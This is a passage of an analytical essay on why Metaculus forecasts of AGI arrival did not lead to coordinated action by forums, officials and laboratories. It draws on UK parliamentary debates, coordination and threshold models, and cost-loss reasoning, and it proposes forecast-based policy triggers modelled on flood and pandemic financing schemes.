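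They objected mainly to the concept of AGI. A model can be dangerous without matching people at everything, so they built the paper around particular capabilities and five scenarios for 2030. If they are right, even a perfectly accurate AGI date wouldn't predict when models become dangerous.

The paper also includes the scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words. A 40 to 50% chance is a "realistic possibility", and "likely" starts at 55%. An analyst who used this scale and accepted Metaculus's median would have told ministers that weak AGI by January 2026 was a realistic possibility. That is a serious warning in Whitehall, but it sounds much milder than "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2026".

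In Parliament, speakers used other evidence. When the House of Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, opened by observing that some language models would probably soon pass the Turing test. He then borrowed the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the small chance of an extreme outcome justifies spending heavily on climate change now, and applied it to superintelligence (Hansard, 2023). He compared AI to the Spanish sails that appeared off the Aztec coast in 1519, and said that something similar might happen "one day in the coming decades". His argument does not depend on when AGI is forecast to arrive, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation whether the median forecast is 2031 or 2057.

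Baroness Stowell, who spoke next, was more worried that "scaremongering about the future" would distract people from present risks and opportunities. Her committee planned to study how language models would develop over the following three years, a period that would have included a Metaculus date of 2026.

The platforms' dates did not become common knowledge in the Lords later either. In February 2026, Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected AGI "between 2040 and 2045, if at all", then immediately asked what the government was doing for small AI companies (Hansard, 2026). Metaculus's median for general AI was around 2032 or 2033 at the time. Some surveys of researchers do give dates similar to his or later, but his remarks show how easily a legislator could use a distant date as a reason to change the subject.

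Ministers have mostly avoided giving dates. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd responded for the government to a question about superintelligent AI, saying that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that people had to take the possibility seriously. She pointed to the government's AI Security Institute as the body that gathers the evidence (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

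### The letter, the statement and the summit

Three public responses in 2023 reached far more people than any forum post. The first was a March open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

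The letter based its case on what existing systems could do, and it included no date for AGI and no reference to a forecasting platform. It described AI as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper in which Microsoft researchers described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. It also complained of an uncontrolled race between laboratories. To show that a pause was possible, the Future of Life Institute pointed to technologies that society had already held back, such as human cloning and heritable changes to human genes.

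The second came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement includes no date, probability or source. O'Brien, covering it for the Associated Press, linked the growing worry to the new generation of chatbots.

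The organisers said in a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to overcome this obstacle and open up discussion. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm does exactly this. The statement contained nothing about when AGI would arrive, so it was weaker evidence about timing than the Metaculus page. But it came closer to being an alarm than any median date had, because a civil servant who wanted to raise the subject at work could now point to signatories such as Hinton and the head of OpenAI, and could expect colleagues to have seen the same news.

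The third was the summit on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said action was urgent because of the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and accelerating investment. The text does not use the term AGI or refer to any forecast. The governments made promises that did not depend on how soon AGI might come: to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, support a research network and meet again in 2024.

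The summit's main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), discusses AI timelines. It cites surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035, forecasts based on trends in computing costs, and companies' hopes of building such systems within the decade. It also notes that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to reach general human-level ability within twenty years. Neither that passage nor its notes mention Metaculus. Elsewhere, *Frontier AI* says that the recent pace of progress had surprised forecasters.

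### Influence or coincidence?

The documented effects of the Metaculus drop are therefore small. Leong called for faster alignment work in response, bloggers and journalists wrote about the drop, and it appeared in one footnote of a British background paper. The letter, the statement and the summit all came within eight months of Leong's second post, but none of their texts credits the forecasts.

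A missing citation doesn't prove that Metaculus had no influence. The extinction statement is one sentence long, and diplomatic declarations rarely have references, so we would not expect either to cite Metaculus even if its drafters had read it. The pause letter has notes and the discussion paper has more than a hundred, so the absence of Metaculus from those two is stronger evidence against influence.

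Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. People at the institute must have known about the forecasts, which may have made some of them more anxious to act, but they chose other evidence when they wrote for the public. They may have thought that a date from Metaculus would persuade few people who had never heard of the site, though nobody involved has documented such a decision.

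Leong's second post and the letter both appeared within about two weeks of GPT-4's release, which could explain why they came so close together. A powerful new model could alarm prominent researchers and lead forecasters to shorten their timelines at the same time, even if neither group paid attention to the other.

Public reaction followed the release of ChatGPT much more closely than it followed the forecasts. In April 2022 the weak-AGI date fell by about a decade, but there was no comparable public response for almost a year. When ChatGPT appeared that November, people began talking about AI widely, though the weak-AGI date barely moved. The general-AI date did fall sharply by the following spring.

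Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, introduced the pause letter in the same way, beginning with ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users by January, and a Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife. About 750 people had forecast on Metaculus's weak-AGI question by that spring. An office worker who mentioned the question's median date would have had to explain Metaculus to colleagues, but could assume that half of them had already tried ChatGPT.

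## Why did attention not turn into coordinated action?

By the autumn of 2023, forum readers, a few journalists and some British officials knew that Metaculus's forecast dates for AGI had moved earlier, but none of them had organised anything in response. There are many possible reasons. Perhaps too few people had seen the dates, or too few trusted forecasts by volunteers on a website. Nobody had agreed what to do when the date reached a given year. The tests for AGI were open to dispute, and the forecast dates kept changing. Those who believed the forecast wanted different things, and companies and governments had a lot to gain by continuing AI development. Most of these explanations are probably true to some extent, but it is harder to tell which of them mattered.

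### Acting only if others act

A laboratory that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and an official who is the only one to bring up AGI may look odd. The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), calls this kind of situation a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if others do too.

Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* gives an example in which you and a colleague are at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to you both to come for a drink, and each of you wants to go only if the other does. You hear the shout and see your colleague look up, so you know she heard it too, but you can't tell whether she saw you. If she didn't, she may think you missed the shout and stay on the bus herself, so you stay on too. You both heard the invitation and would have liked the drink, but it wasn't common knowledge that you had both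 heard it.

Chwe found that popular television programmes can charge advertisers more per viewer than less popular ones, and that the companies willing to pay extra tend to sell things people want more when others buy them. These companies are paying for common knowledge. Someone watching the Super Bowl knows that millions of others are seeing the same advertisement, but a Metaculus page doesn't give its readers that kind of knowledge.

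Chwe describes a more direct test in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015). Eric Arias studied a radio-style soap opera against violence towards women in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who heard it at home on a CD player did not change their attitudes significantly. Hearing the same programme over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did have an effect. Villagers may also have talked more about a programme they had all heard, so common knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

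### The extra weight of a public date

The economists Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much more a public signal should count. In their model, everyone wants to be right about some unknown quantity and also wants to be close to what others do. If r is the weight on matching others, between 0 and 1, each person's best choice is

(1 − r) × (estimate of the quantity) + r × (estimate of the average choice).

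Each person has a private signal that nobody else sees, and everyone sees the same public signal. If the two are equally accurate, someone who cared only about being right would weight them equally. Someone who also wants to match what others do gives the public signal more weight, because everyone sees it and it better predicts their actions. Its weight is α / (α + β(1 − r)), where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private one, and r is the share of a person's payoff that depends on matching others. With equal precision and r = 0.5, the public signal gets two thirds of the weight.

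Suppose a ministry planner's own reading suggests AGI in 2043, while an equally reliable public forecast gives 2031. She would plan for 2037 if she cared only about being right, but she should plan for 2035 if she cares just as much about staying in step with other ministries.

The same effect magnifies the impact of errors in the public date. If the date is six years too early, it makes everyone's plans four years too early instead of three. Morris and Shin show that a more accurate public signal can even make people worse off overall if they already have good private information and the signal draws them away from it.

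This assumes that the public signal is common knowledge. If a dozen officials each see the Metaculus page but none knows that the others have seen it, they can't use it to predict what the others will do, so each gives it only the ordinary half of the weight.

Wanting to act as others do can also keep people from changing their behaviour. *Coordination and Social Distancing* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2020) models the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when it was awkward to refuse an invitation. In the model, people base their expectations of others on the old level of contact, so they adjust too slowly, and clear national statements can speed them up. The model shows only that sensible people could get stuck in this way, but an official who would have felt silly raising AGI in a meeting in 2022 was in much the same position.

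### One missing person in a crowd of a hundred

Whether a group acts also depends on how its members differ. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

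In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0 through 99, everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as decent citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter warns that we can't infer people's attitudes from what the group did. If a hundred officials all stayed silent about AGI, they may have been unconcerned, or nearly all of them may have been waiting for one or two others to speak.

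When a share r of people is acting, the share acting in the next round is F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also applied this to bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the process stops at about four people, but with 13, practically everyone joins.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes act a little before their threshold or hold back a little after it. At one of the noise levels they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees one other person acting has about a 45% chance of joining in each round, so the gap in Granovetter's second crowd soon closes. They found that small amounts of randomness made outcomes depend less on accidents like this gap and more on how strongly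 the group wanted to act.

Bad luck with thresholds is therefore a poor explanation for many months of silence. Some people on the forums were also willing to go first. One user had called for an alarm in April 2022, and within days Leong called for faster alignment work.

### Did too few people know?

The forecast's small audience is enough to explain why governments and the general public didn't act on it. Most people had never seen the date, so they couldn't have reacted to it.

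A lack of common knowledge doesn't explain what happened on the forums. In April 2022 the forecast date was close to common knowledge there, since Scott Alexander told his readers that everyone had been talking about it. Chwe's work on social networks suggests why. Where people's friends also know each other, news spreads slowly to outsiders, but members have a good idea of what the others know. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are roughly like this. If common knowledge had been the only thing missing, their users should have been the first to act together. However, they knew they could achieve little without laboratories or governments.

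### No agreed step, and several rival ones

Disagreement about what to do fits what happened on the forums better. In the comments on *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, people who accepted that AGI might be close disagreed about whom to approach. One commenter wanted to go to decision-makers, because public opinion changes slowly. Another imagined a crowd outside DeepMind with banners asking it to align AI. A third, though very unsure, thought it might be easier to frighten the public into shutting the field down than to explain alignment to them. Others suggested paying the laboratories to hire more safety researchers, but someone who had spoken to members of those teams replied that they lacked talent more than money.

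Granovetter's model shows how such a split can prevent people from acting. In his first crowd, all 100 people end up acting. If they are dealt out in turn among four plans, the first plan gets the people with thresholds 0, 4, 8 and so on. If each person then counts only the others following the same plan, the person with threshold 0 acts, but the next person on that plan needs to see four people acting. Nobody starts the other three plans, because their lowest thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. One person acts instead of 100, even though everyone's threshold is the same as before.

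The pause letter of March 2023 contained one specific request, which makes it a rough test of this explanation. It soon had more than 1,100 signatures, so a concrete proposal could evidently bring people together, at least when they only had to sign. The leading laboratories did not agree to the pause.

### Moving dates and disputed tests

Changes in the forecast dates probably mattered less in 2022 and 2023 than they have since. By March 2023, the dates had mostly fallen for a year, so anyone put off by the earlier ups and downs had less reason to hesitate. Yet people had proposed more in April 2022 than they did in March 2023. By contrast, an official who announced a plan in February 2025 based on a general-AI date of April 2030 would have had to defend it in October, when the date was June 2033. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because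 people felt that noise in the monthly figures was unsettling the markets.

People made general statements without precise definitions. The heads of leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, which defines none of its terms. Definitions matter more when a step requires a large sacrifice. A company that had promised to stop training at "weak AGI" could argue for months about whether its model had explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No company had made such a promise, so we can't tell from these two years how much the wording of the questions hindered coordinated action.

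### Distrust

Some forum readers did not trust the forecasts, and the British officials also doubted them. The extinction statement, which famous people signed, had much more effect than the median prediction of unknown forecasters.

But the statement also had far more press coverage, and people could agree with it without accepting a date. Any of these differences could explain its greater reach. Some people who ignored Metaculus may have distrusted it, but others had surely never heard of it.

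### What companies and states stood to gain

Common knowledge helps only if people want to act once others do. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint pause at 3, carrying on together at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If carrying on while the other pauses is worth 2, each would rather pause as long as the other does, and a credible alarm might solve their coordination problem. If it is worth 4, each does better by carrying on whatever the other does. Even a perfect alarm would not make them pause in that case, and they would need penalties or an enforceable agreement.

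The forum users who disagreed in April 2022 about whether rival powers would hold back were in effect arguing about that number.

The laboratories carried on in 2023, but we would expect that in both cases, so it doesn't settle the argument. Even when the value is 2, a laboratory that expects its rival to carry on should carry on too.

Commercial gain is a poor explanation for inaction on the forums, where most users had no laboratory to protect, though it is a better one for the companies. Several of these obstacles could each have been enough to prevent coordination, so removing one might have changed nothing. For example, even if every minister had known the Metaculus date in April 2022, they would have had no plan to agree on.

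### Grace: people don't wait for alarms

Katja Grace thinks the search for a missing alarm starts from a mistake, because fire alarms rarely work the way Yudkowsky describes, even for fires. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she discusses a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings. The person who is alone jumps up to investigate, while the one sitting with actors stays put. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions and leave quickly once someone in a vest tells them to. Grace concludes that authority causes much of the response that Yudkowsky credits to common knowledge.

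She thinks that without an authority, concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. She sees the same pattern in larger dangers. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated, and the American bans on the chemicals responsible came after a 1976 National Academy of Sciences report supported them. A few biologists worried about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them to the end.

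Grace also doubts that the fear of looking scared is the main thing holding people back. The students who stayed in the smoky room said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. She finds it just as hard to do conspicuous things unrelated to danger, such as wearing a cape in public. She thinks people mostly dislike standing out. Once a worried group has formed, its members may even win approval by worrying more.

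The events of 2022 and 2023 look more like her account than like an alarm going off. People went from forum posts to an open letter, a statement by famous researchers and a summit in about nineteen months, and each step probably made the next less awkward. On this view, the Metaculus date was one more thing a worried person could point to, along with GPT-4 or a survey. One reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* similarly argued that there had already been many alarms and nobody could know which would be the last.

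Still, Grace's historical examples are mostly dangers that people did take up, so we can't use them to estimate how often concern died out in the first conversation. She also doesn't claim that the process is fast enough. She writes in a footnote that she expects the moment for joint action on AI to come later than she would like, and suspects it will be too late. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's view, and she mainly disagrees with him about the remedy. She would rather make it easier for people to voice concern than tell them that no alarm is coming and they must act now.

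### Barnett: society reacts to what it can see

Matthew Barnett, who had conceded his bet against the alarm that March, was more optimistic. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society would ignore the approach of dangerous AI. Within a year there had been a pause letter, the extinction statement, a hearing in Congress, a summit, and an executive order from President Biden, all while AI still had very little effect on the economy. He thought impressive language models had prompted most of this response, and expected rules to get stricter as AI became more capable. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

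If Barnett is right, the weak response to Metaculus needs no special explanation, because people react to AI systems they can use rather than to forecasts. The timing supports him, since the public began to talk about AI when ChatGPT appeared, not when the forecast dates moved earlier. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, gives another reason for his confidence: he finds it hard to name any technology that society clearly regulates too little. He worried instead that governments would regulate hastily and badly.

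Barnett explained in the comments on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that he was predicting the direction of policy, not calling existing policy sufficient. A commenter replied that it was less obvious the trend would continue without intervention. The events of 2023 give that doubt some support, because the groups behind the pause letter and the extinction statement had worried about AI before ChatGPT. Their efforts coincided with the new models, so we can't tell how society would have responded to the models alone. Policy can also change direction, as it did when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though one reversal doesn't refute a forecast about 2035.

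### Was doing little reasonable?

The lack of coordinated action may also have been reasonable. The forecast was noisy, and people define general AI in different ways. In the year after April 2022, the implied chance of general AI by 2032 rose from 25% to about 50%. If a precaution helps only when general AI arrives by then, it is worth taking when that chance is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The rise should therefore have changed people's minds only about precautions that cost between a quarter and a half of what they would save. A small monitoring office that costs a tenth of what it would save was already worth setting up at 25%, and a long pause that costs 60% of what it would save was still not worth it at 50%.

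This is a good reason not to expect a burst of activity just because a date has moved, but it doesn't explain why people hadn't already taken the easy precautions. In most cases, nobody made the calculation. The British officials did consider platform forecasts and, as this view would lead us to expect, gave reasons for relying on them only a little. Lord Ranger simply quoted a later date. The forecasts were also less noisy in one respect than a critic might assume, because most of their errors on AI benchmark questions have been underestimates of progress.

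### How to tell the remaining explanations apart

The reactions of 2022 and 2023 don't show whether officials and laboratory staff doubted the forecast, were embarrassed to mention it, or assumed that colleagues would not take it seriously. Researchers could survey them anonymously, asking when they expect AGI to arrive and what they think the average estimate in their office is. If people privately give early dates but think everyone else expects late ones, they are like the students in the smoke experiment. If both answers are late, they don't believe AGI is close. If both are early and nobody speaks up, the obstacle is more likely to be the lack of a plan or the personal consequences of speaking up.

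Testing whether distrust was the cause would require an experiment, which could follow the one in Oaxaca. Researchers would send the same date to several hundred officials, attribute it to Metaculus for half of them and to a panel of well-known AI scientists for the rest, and tell half of each group that all their colleagues had received it too. They would then measure what the officials did, such as putting AGI on a meeting agenda, because someone can believe a date without acting on it. If officials acted more when the date came from the scientists, the problem was distrust, and if they acted more when told that their colleagues had received it, the problwas a lack of common knowledge.

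The most informative evidence about companies and states would be their response to an offer to pause if their rivals also pause and let inspectors check. A laboratory that continues only because it fears falling behind should accept. If a laboratory refuses even though it trusts the inspectors, it probably expects to gain more by continuing, and an earlier AGI forecast on Metaculus would give it little reason to stop.

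## How could a forecast be made into a recognised trigger?

A trigger would avoid some of these obstacles, because the parties agree in advance what they will do and nobody has to be the first to speak up. Relief agencies already use forecasts this way for floods and droughts. In 2025 they activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

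Anyone turning an AGI forecast into a recognised trigger would have to choose an event, a statistic, a threshold and how long the forecast must stay past that threshold. They would also have to decide who certifies that the trigger has been met, what happens next and when the commitment ends.

### A flood trigger in Bangladesh

In late June 2020, UN officials approved a plan for floods on the Jamuna river (Hassan 2021, *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*). Agencies would prepare when a global model forecast, about ten days ahead, at least a 50% chance that the flow at one gauging station would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. The river reaches that flow about once in five years. The agencies would go ahead in full when Bangladesh's own five-day forecast predicted water 85 centimetres above the official danger level.

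A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society checked the forecasts twice a day. The global model reached 50% on the afternoon of Saturday 4 July. The UN's emergency fund had already approved the money and written the letters to each agency, so it released the funds within four hours, its fastest release ever. The five-day forecast reached its threshold on 11 July, and so did the river on 14 July. More than 220,000 people received help before the water became life-threatening. Some of that help was cash payments of $53 from the World Food Programme, which came 100 days earlier than in the 2019 floods, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*.

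The ten-day forecast behind this success was not very good. Hassan reports that, in a test of the rule on records going back to 1987, the readiness condition would have been met five times before 2020, but a flood above the higher threshold followed only twice. Three other floods passed that threshold without any ten-day warning. The agencies used the forecast anyway because getting ready is fairly cheap and the five-day forecast could release the money even without the earlier warning.

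A forecast of AGI therefore doesn't have to be excellent to be useful in a trigger. But the flood planners could use more than thirty years of records to estimate how often they would act in vain. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can test an AGI trigger in the same way.

### Choosing the event

The planners in Bangladesh based their flood threshold on when people had to leave their homes. Surveyors measured houses in one district and asked residents, who said they had to leave when water covered the floor. That happened when the river was about one metre above the danger level. The five-day forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners lowered the threshold from 100 to 85 centimetres.

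Nobody has done the equivalent of that house survey for AGI. The two Metaculus questions define their events by Atari games, exam scores and a model car, and nobody has shown that anything dangerous starts when a system passes those tests. The choice of question also makes a large difference, since the weak-AGI median was less than five years away by December 2022 but the general-AI median did not get that close until mid-2026.

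It would be better to forecast the event that the planned action is meant to prevent or prepare for. A government that wants to be ready for mass unemployment should use a question about AI replacing workers, and one that fears engineered diseases should use a question about those. Such questions have attracted few forecasters, but a government could pay people to answer them, as Open Philanthropy did for its questions on AI progress.

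An AGI trigger could also include an allowance like the planners' 15 centimetres. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's results on benchmarks, which is a reason to set the trigger's threshold lower. Nobody knows how much lower it should be, because no forecast of AGI itself has resolved yet.

### The chance at which acting pays

Suppose a precaution costs C. If AGI arrives without the precaution in place, the loss is L. The precaution prevents a share e of that loss, and p is the probability that AGI arrives during the period it covers.

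Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − e)L, which is the cost of the precaution plus the part of the loss that it can't prevent. The precaution is worth taking when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

and subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides gives

p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

If the precaution costs £1 billion (C), the loss would be £50 billion (L) and the precaution would prevent a fifth of that loss (e = 0.2), the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 50), or 10%. At a 10% chance of AGI, the precaution prevents an expected loss of £1 billion, equal to its cost. At 50%, it prevents an expected loss of £5 billion. A government that waits for 50% therefore does nothing while the chance rises from 10%, even though acting would have been worth up to five times its cost.

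A median date marks a 50% chance of AGI arriving, so it is the wrong thing to watch when the possible loss is large enough to justify acting at a lower probability. The chance of arrival within the next few years is more useful, because an official can compare it directly with the threshold for acting, and Metaculus could calculate it from the probability curves it already collects.

Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives it for precautions that prevent the whole loss, so e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. It lists estimates of that ratio from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Under the rule, a council with a ratio of 0.125 should grit its roads whenever the chance of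 ice is above 12.5%.

Richardson also found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worthless to anyone whose ratio was below about 0.2 or above about 0.6, while a forecast that gave probabilities helped a much wider range of users. A median date has a similar defect, since it suits only people whose threshold is near 50%.

People will disagree about what to put into the formula. L has to be the average loss over all the ways AGI might arrive. If one arrival in five would cause a loss of 50 and the other four would cause none, the average is 10 and the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 50%. Two ministers could accept the same Metaculus forecast and still want very different thresholds because one thinks AGI is much more dangerous than the other does.

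Several triggers make more sense than one, because cheap precautions are worth taking at a lower probability than expensive ones. A single trigger would start the cheap ones too late or the expensive ones too early. In Bangladesh, the agencies used one forecast to start preparing and another to go ahead in full.

The forecast period also matters. Five days' warning of a flood is enough time to send people cash, but not to build an embankment. A regulator that takes three years to set up would do nothing about an AGI that arrives in two. For such a slow precaution, the relevant p is the chance that AGI arrives after the work is finished, and a government has to start while AGI still looks fairly distant.

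### How many false alarms will people tolerate?

If a trigger fires when a well-calibrated forecast reaches 10%, the event fails to happen nine times out of ten, and people may stop paying attention. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith work out how this loss of attention affects the best threshold.

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts to warn his village of a wolf. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour to answer him, the shout costs the village $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The first cost is a tenth of the second, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. But the villagers in the fable stop answering him after two or three false alarms.

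In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so 30% respond if the forecaster warns at 30%, and everyone responds if the forecaster warns only when certain. If every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common and responding costs almost nothing, the expected loss that a threshold t prevents is proportional to

t × (1 − t²) / 2.

The factor t represents the people who respond, and the other factor represents the danger covered by the warnings. Their product is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. Without false-alarm fatigue, the best threshold would be close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings, which looks far too high under the ordinary cost–loss rule but sensible under this one.

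That result seems to support using the median as a threshold after all, but it depends heavily on how impatient people are with false alarms. Roulston and Smith chose the link between threshold and response for simplicity, and they say the real one is poorly understood. With a more patient public and a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, their best threshold is about 30%. When events are rare and the public is very impatient, raising the threshold hardly helps, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters almost never issue.

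The model also describes people who are free to ignore a warning. False alarms are less likely to stop a payment that a fund has already approved, so a binding trigger can use a lower threshold than a public alarm can. But a parliament embarrassed by a false alarm can still repeal the commitment. Ministers who adopted a 10% trigger would be wise to explain at the outset that it will probably fire without AGI following.

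### Running rules on the Metaculus record

The Metaculus series is long enough to show when some simple rules would have fired. Three possible rules are to fire when the median falls by five years within a month, when it is less than ten years away, or when it is less than five years away.

The drop in the weak-AGI median that Leong reported triggers the sudden-fall rule in April 2022. The general-AI median probably triggers it in the same weeks.

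This rule can miss a steady decline, such as the general-AI median's fall of about nine years between October 2022 and spring 2023, which averaged less than two years a month. It may also have fired in 2020, when the weak-AGI median dropped eighteen years in about seven months. That drop started from the forecasts of only about twenty people and later reversed. The worst fault is that a median less than five years away can't fall by five years, so the rule stops working just as AGI gets close. The general-AI median is now less than five years away. A rule that fires when the remaining wait halves would not have this problem.

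The ten-year rule fires on the general-AI question in spring 2023, around the time *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* appeared. Every reading recorded since then has been under ten years.

The five-year rule almost fired in early 2025. A Metaculus page archived that February gave a median of 4 April 2030, about six weeks past the five-year limit. The median then moved later, and by late October it was more than seven and a half years away. The rule fired in mid-2026, by 26 July at the latest, when Metaculus showed November 2030.

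The table also includes a rule of the kind the cost–loss calculation supports. It is triggered when there is at least a 25% chance of general AI within three years, which is the case whenever the lower quartile date is less than three years away. The figures for April 2022 come from a reader's reply to Gaensbauer.

| Date of forecast | Years to median | Years to lower quartile date | Median under ten years away | Median under five years away | 25% chance within three years |
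|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | about 23 | about 10 | no | no | no |
| Spring 2023 | 8.5 | | yes | no | |
| By February 2025 | 5.1 | 1.6 | yes | no | yes |
| By August 2025 | 6.9 | 2.3 | yes | no | yes |
| 30 October 2025 | 7.6 | 3.0 | yes | no | yes, by 17 days |
| By June 2026 | 6.6 | 2.8 | yes | no | yes |
| By 26 July 2026 | 4.3 | 1.7 | yes | yes | yes |

The waits in the rows marked "by" are counted from the latest date the forecast could have been made, so the true waits may be a little longer. For June 2026, the difference could change the last column to "no".

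The 25% rule had fired by February 2025, about seventeen months before the five-year rule. A 10% threshold would have fired even earlier. The quartile dates don't show when the forecast crossed 10%, but if we assume the same chance of arrival every year, the April 2022 forecast implies about an 8% chance of AGI within three years, and the spring 2023 forecast implies about 22%. This estimate is rough, because forecasters may think AGI is less likely next year than the year after. If it is about right, a government with the costs and losses in the earlier example should have acted in late 2022 or early 2023. Under the five-year rule, it would have waited until the summer of 2026.

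All of these rules use the time left until the median date instead of the date itself, which matters because the median drifts later as years pass without AGI. A rule such as "act when the median is before 2035" could switch off simply because a few uneventful years had passed.

### How long must the threshold hold?

In Bangladesh, the floodwater had to stay above the higher threshold for 72 hours. The first wave of the 2020 season passed that threshold on 29 June but stayed above it for only 39 hours. The wave that arrived on 14 July stayed above it for six and a half days.

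An AGI trigger could similarly require a condition to hold for, say, ninety days, to protect it against the kind of movement that followed Scott Alexander's column in April 2022. The weak-AGI median was a little more than ten years away on the evening of 19 April and a little less by 5:30 the next morning, so a ten-year rule on that question would have fired overnight. With a ninety-day condition, it would have fired in mid-July. The median had moved to 2029 by then, so the government would have reached the same decision three months later.

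The ninety-day condition would have been more useful in early 2025. If the general-AI median had been two months earlier that February, it would have triggered the five-year rule, and by August the government would have been defending a plan based on a wait that had since grown to nearly seven years. The condition might have prevented that, but the record has too few readings from that spring to be sure. For the mid-2026 crossing, the condition could have been met by late October if the median stayed less than five years away.

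But a ninety-day condition would not have screened out the 2020 drop in the forecast. Readers of Leong's post put the weak-AGI date at 2032 in both August and November 2020, and the date did not reach 2047 until October 2021. To exclude that episode, the condition would have to last about a year, which is a long delay when the median is four years away. Requiring a minimum number of forecasters would probably have worked better.

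A separate threshold for stopping also helps. If a programme starts when the median is less than five years away and stops once it is more than five, a few weeks of ordinary movement could start and cancel it repeatedly. If it stops only when the median is more than seven years away, small movements around five years would not cancel it. The long shift to later dates in 2025 would still have ended it, as it should have.

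### The pandemic insurance that paid late

The World Bank built a trigger of a very different kind after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was supposed to get money to the poorest countries during a large outbreak. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions, and donor countries paid the premiums. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the conditions for a coronavirus:

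- The outbreak had to have at least 250 cases, and laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- At least 250 people had to have died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank, with at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries.
- At least twelve weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began.
- The number of cases in those countries had to be growing exponentially.

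Covid-19 first satisfied the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR Worldwide, the independent company that did the calculation, needed another week of data to confirm it and reported on 17 April that the outbreak met every condition. On 27 April a committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last of the money reached them by 30 September.

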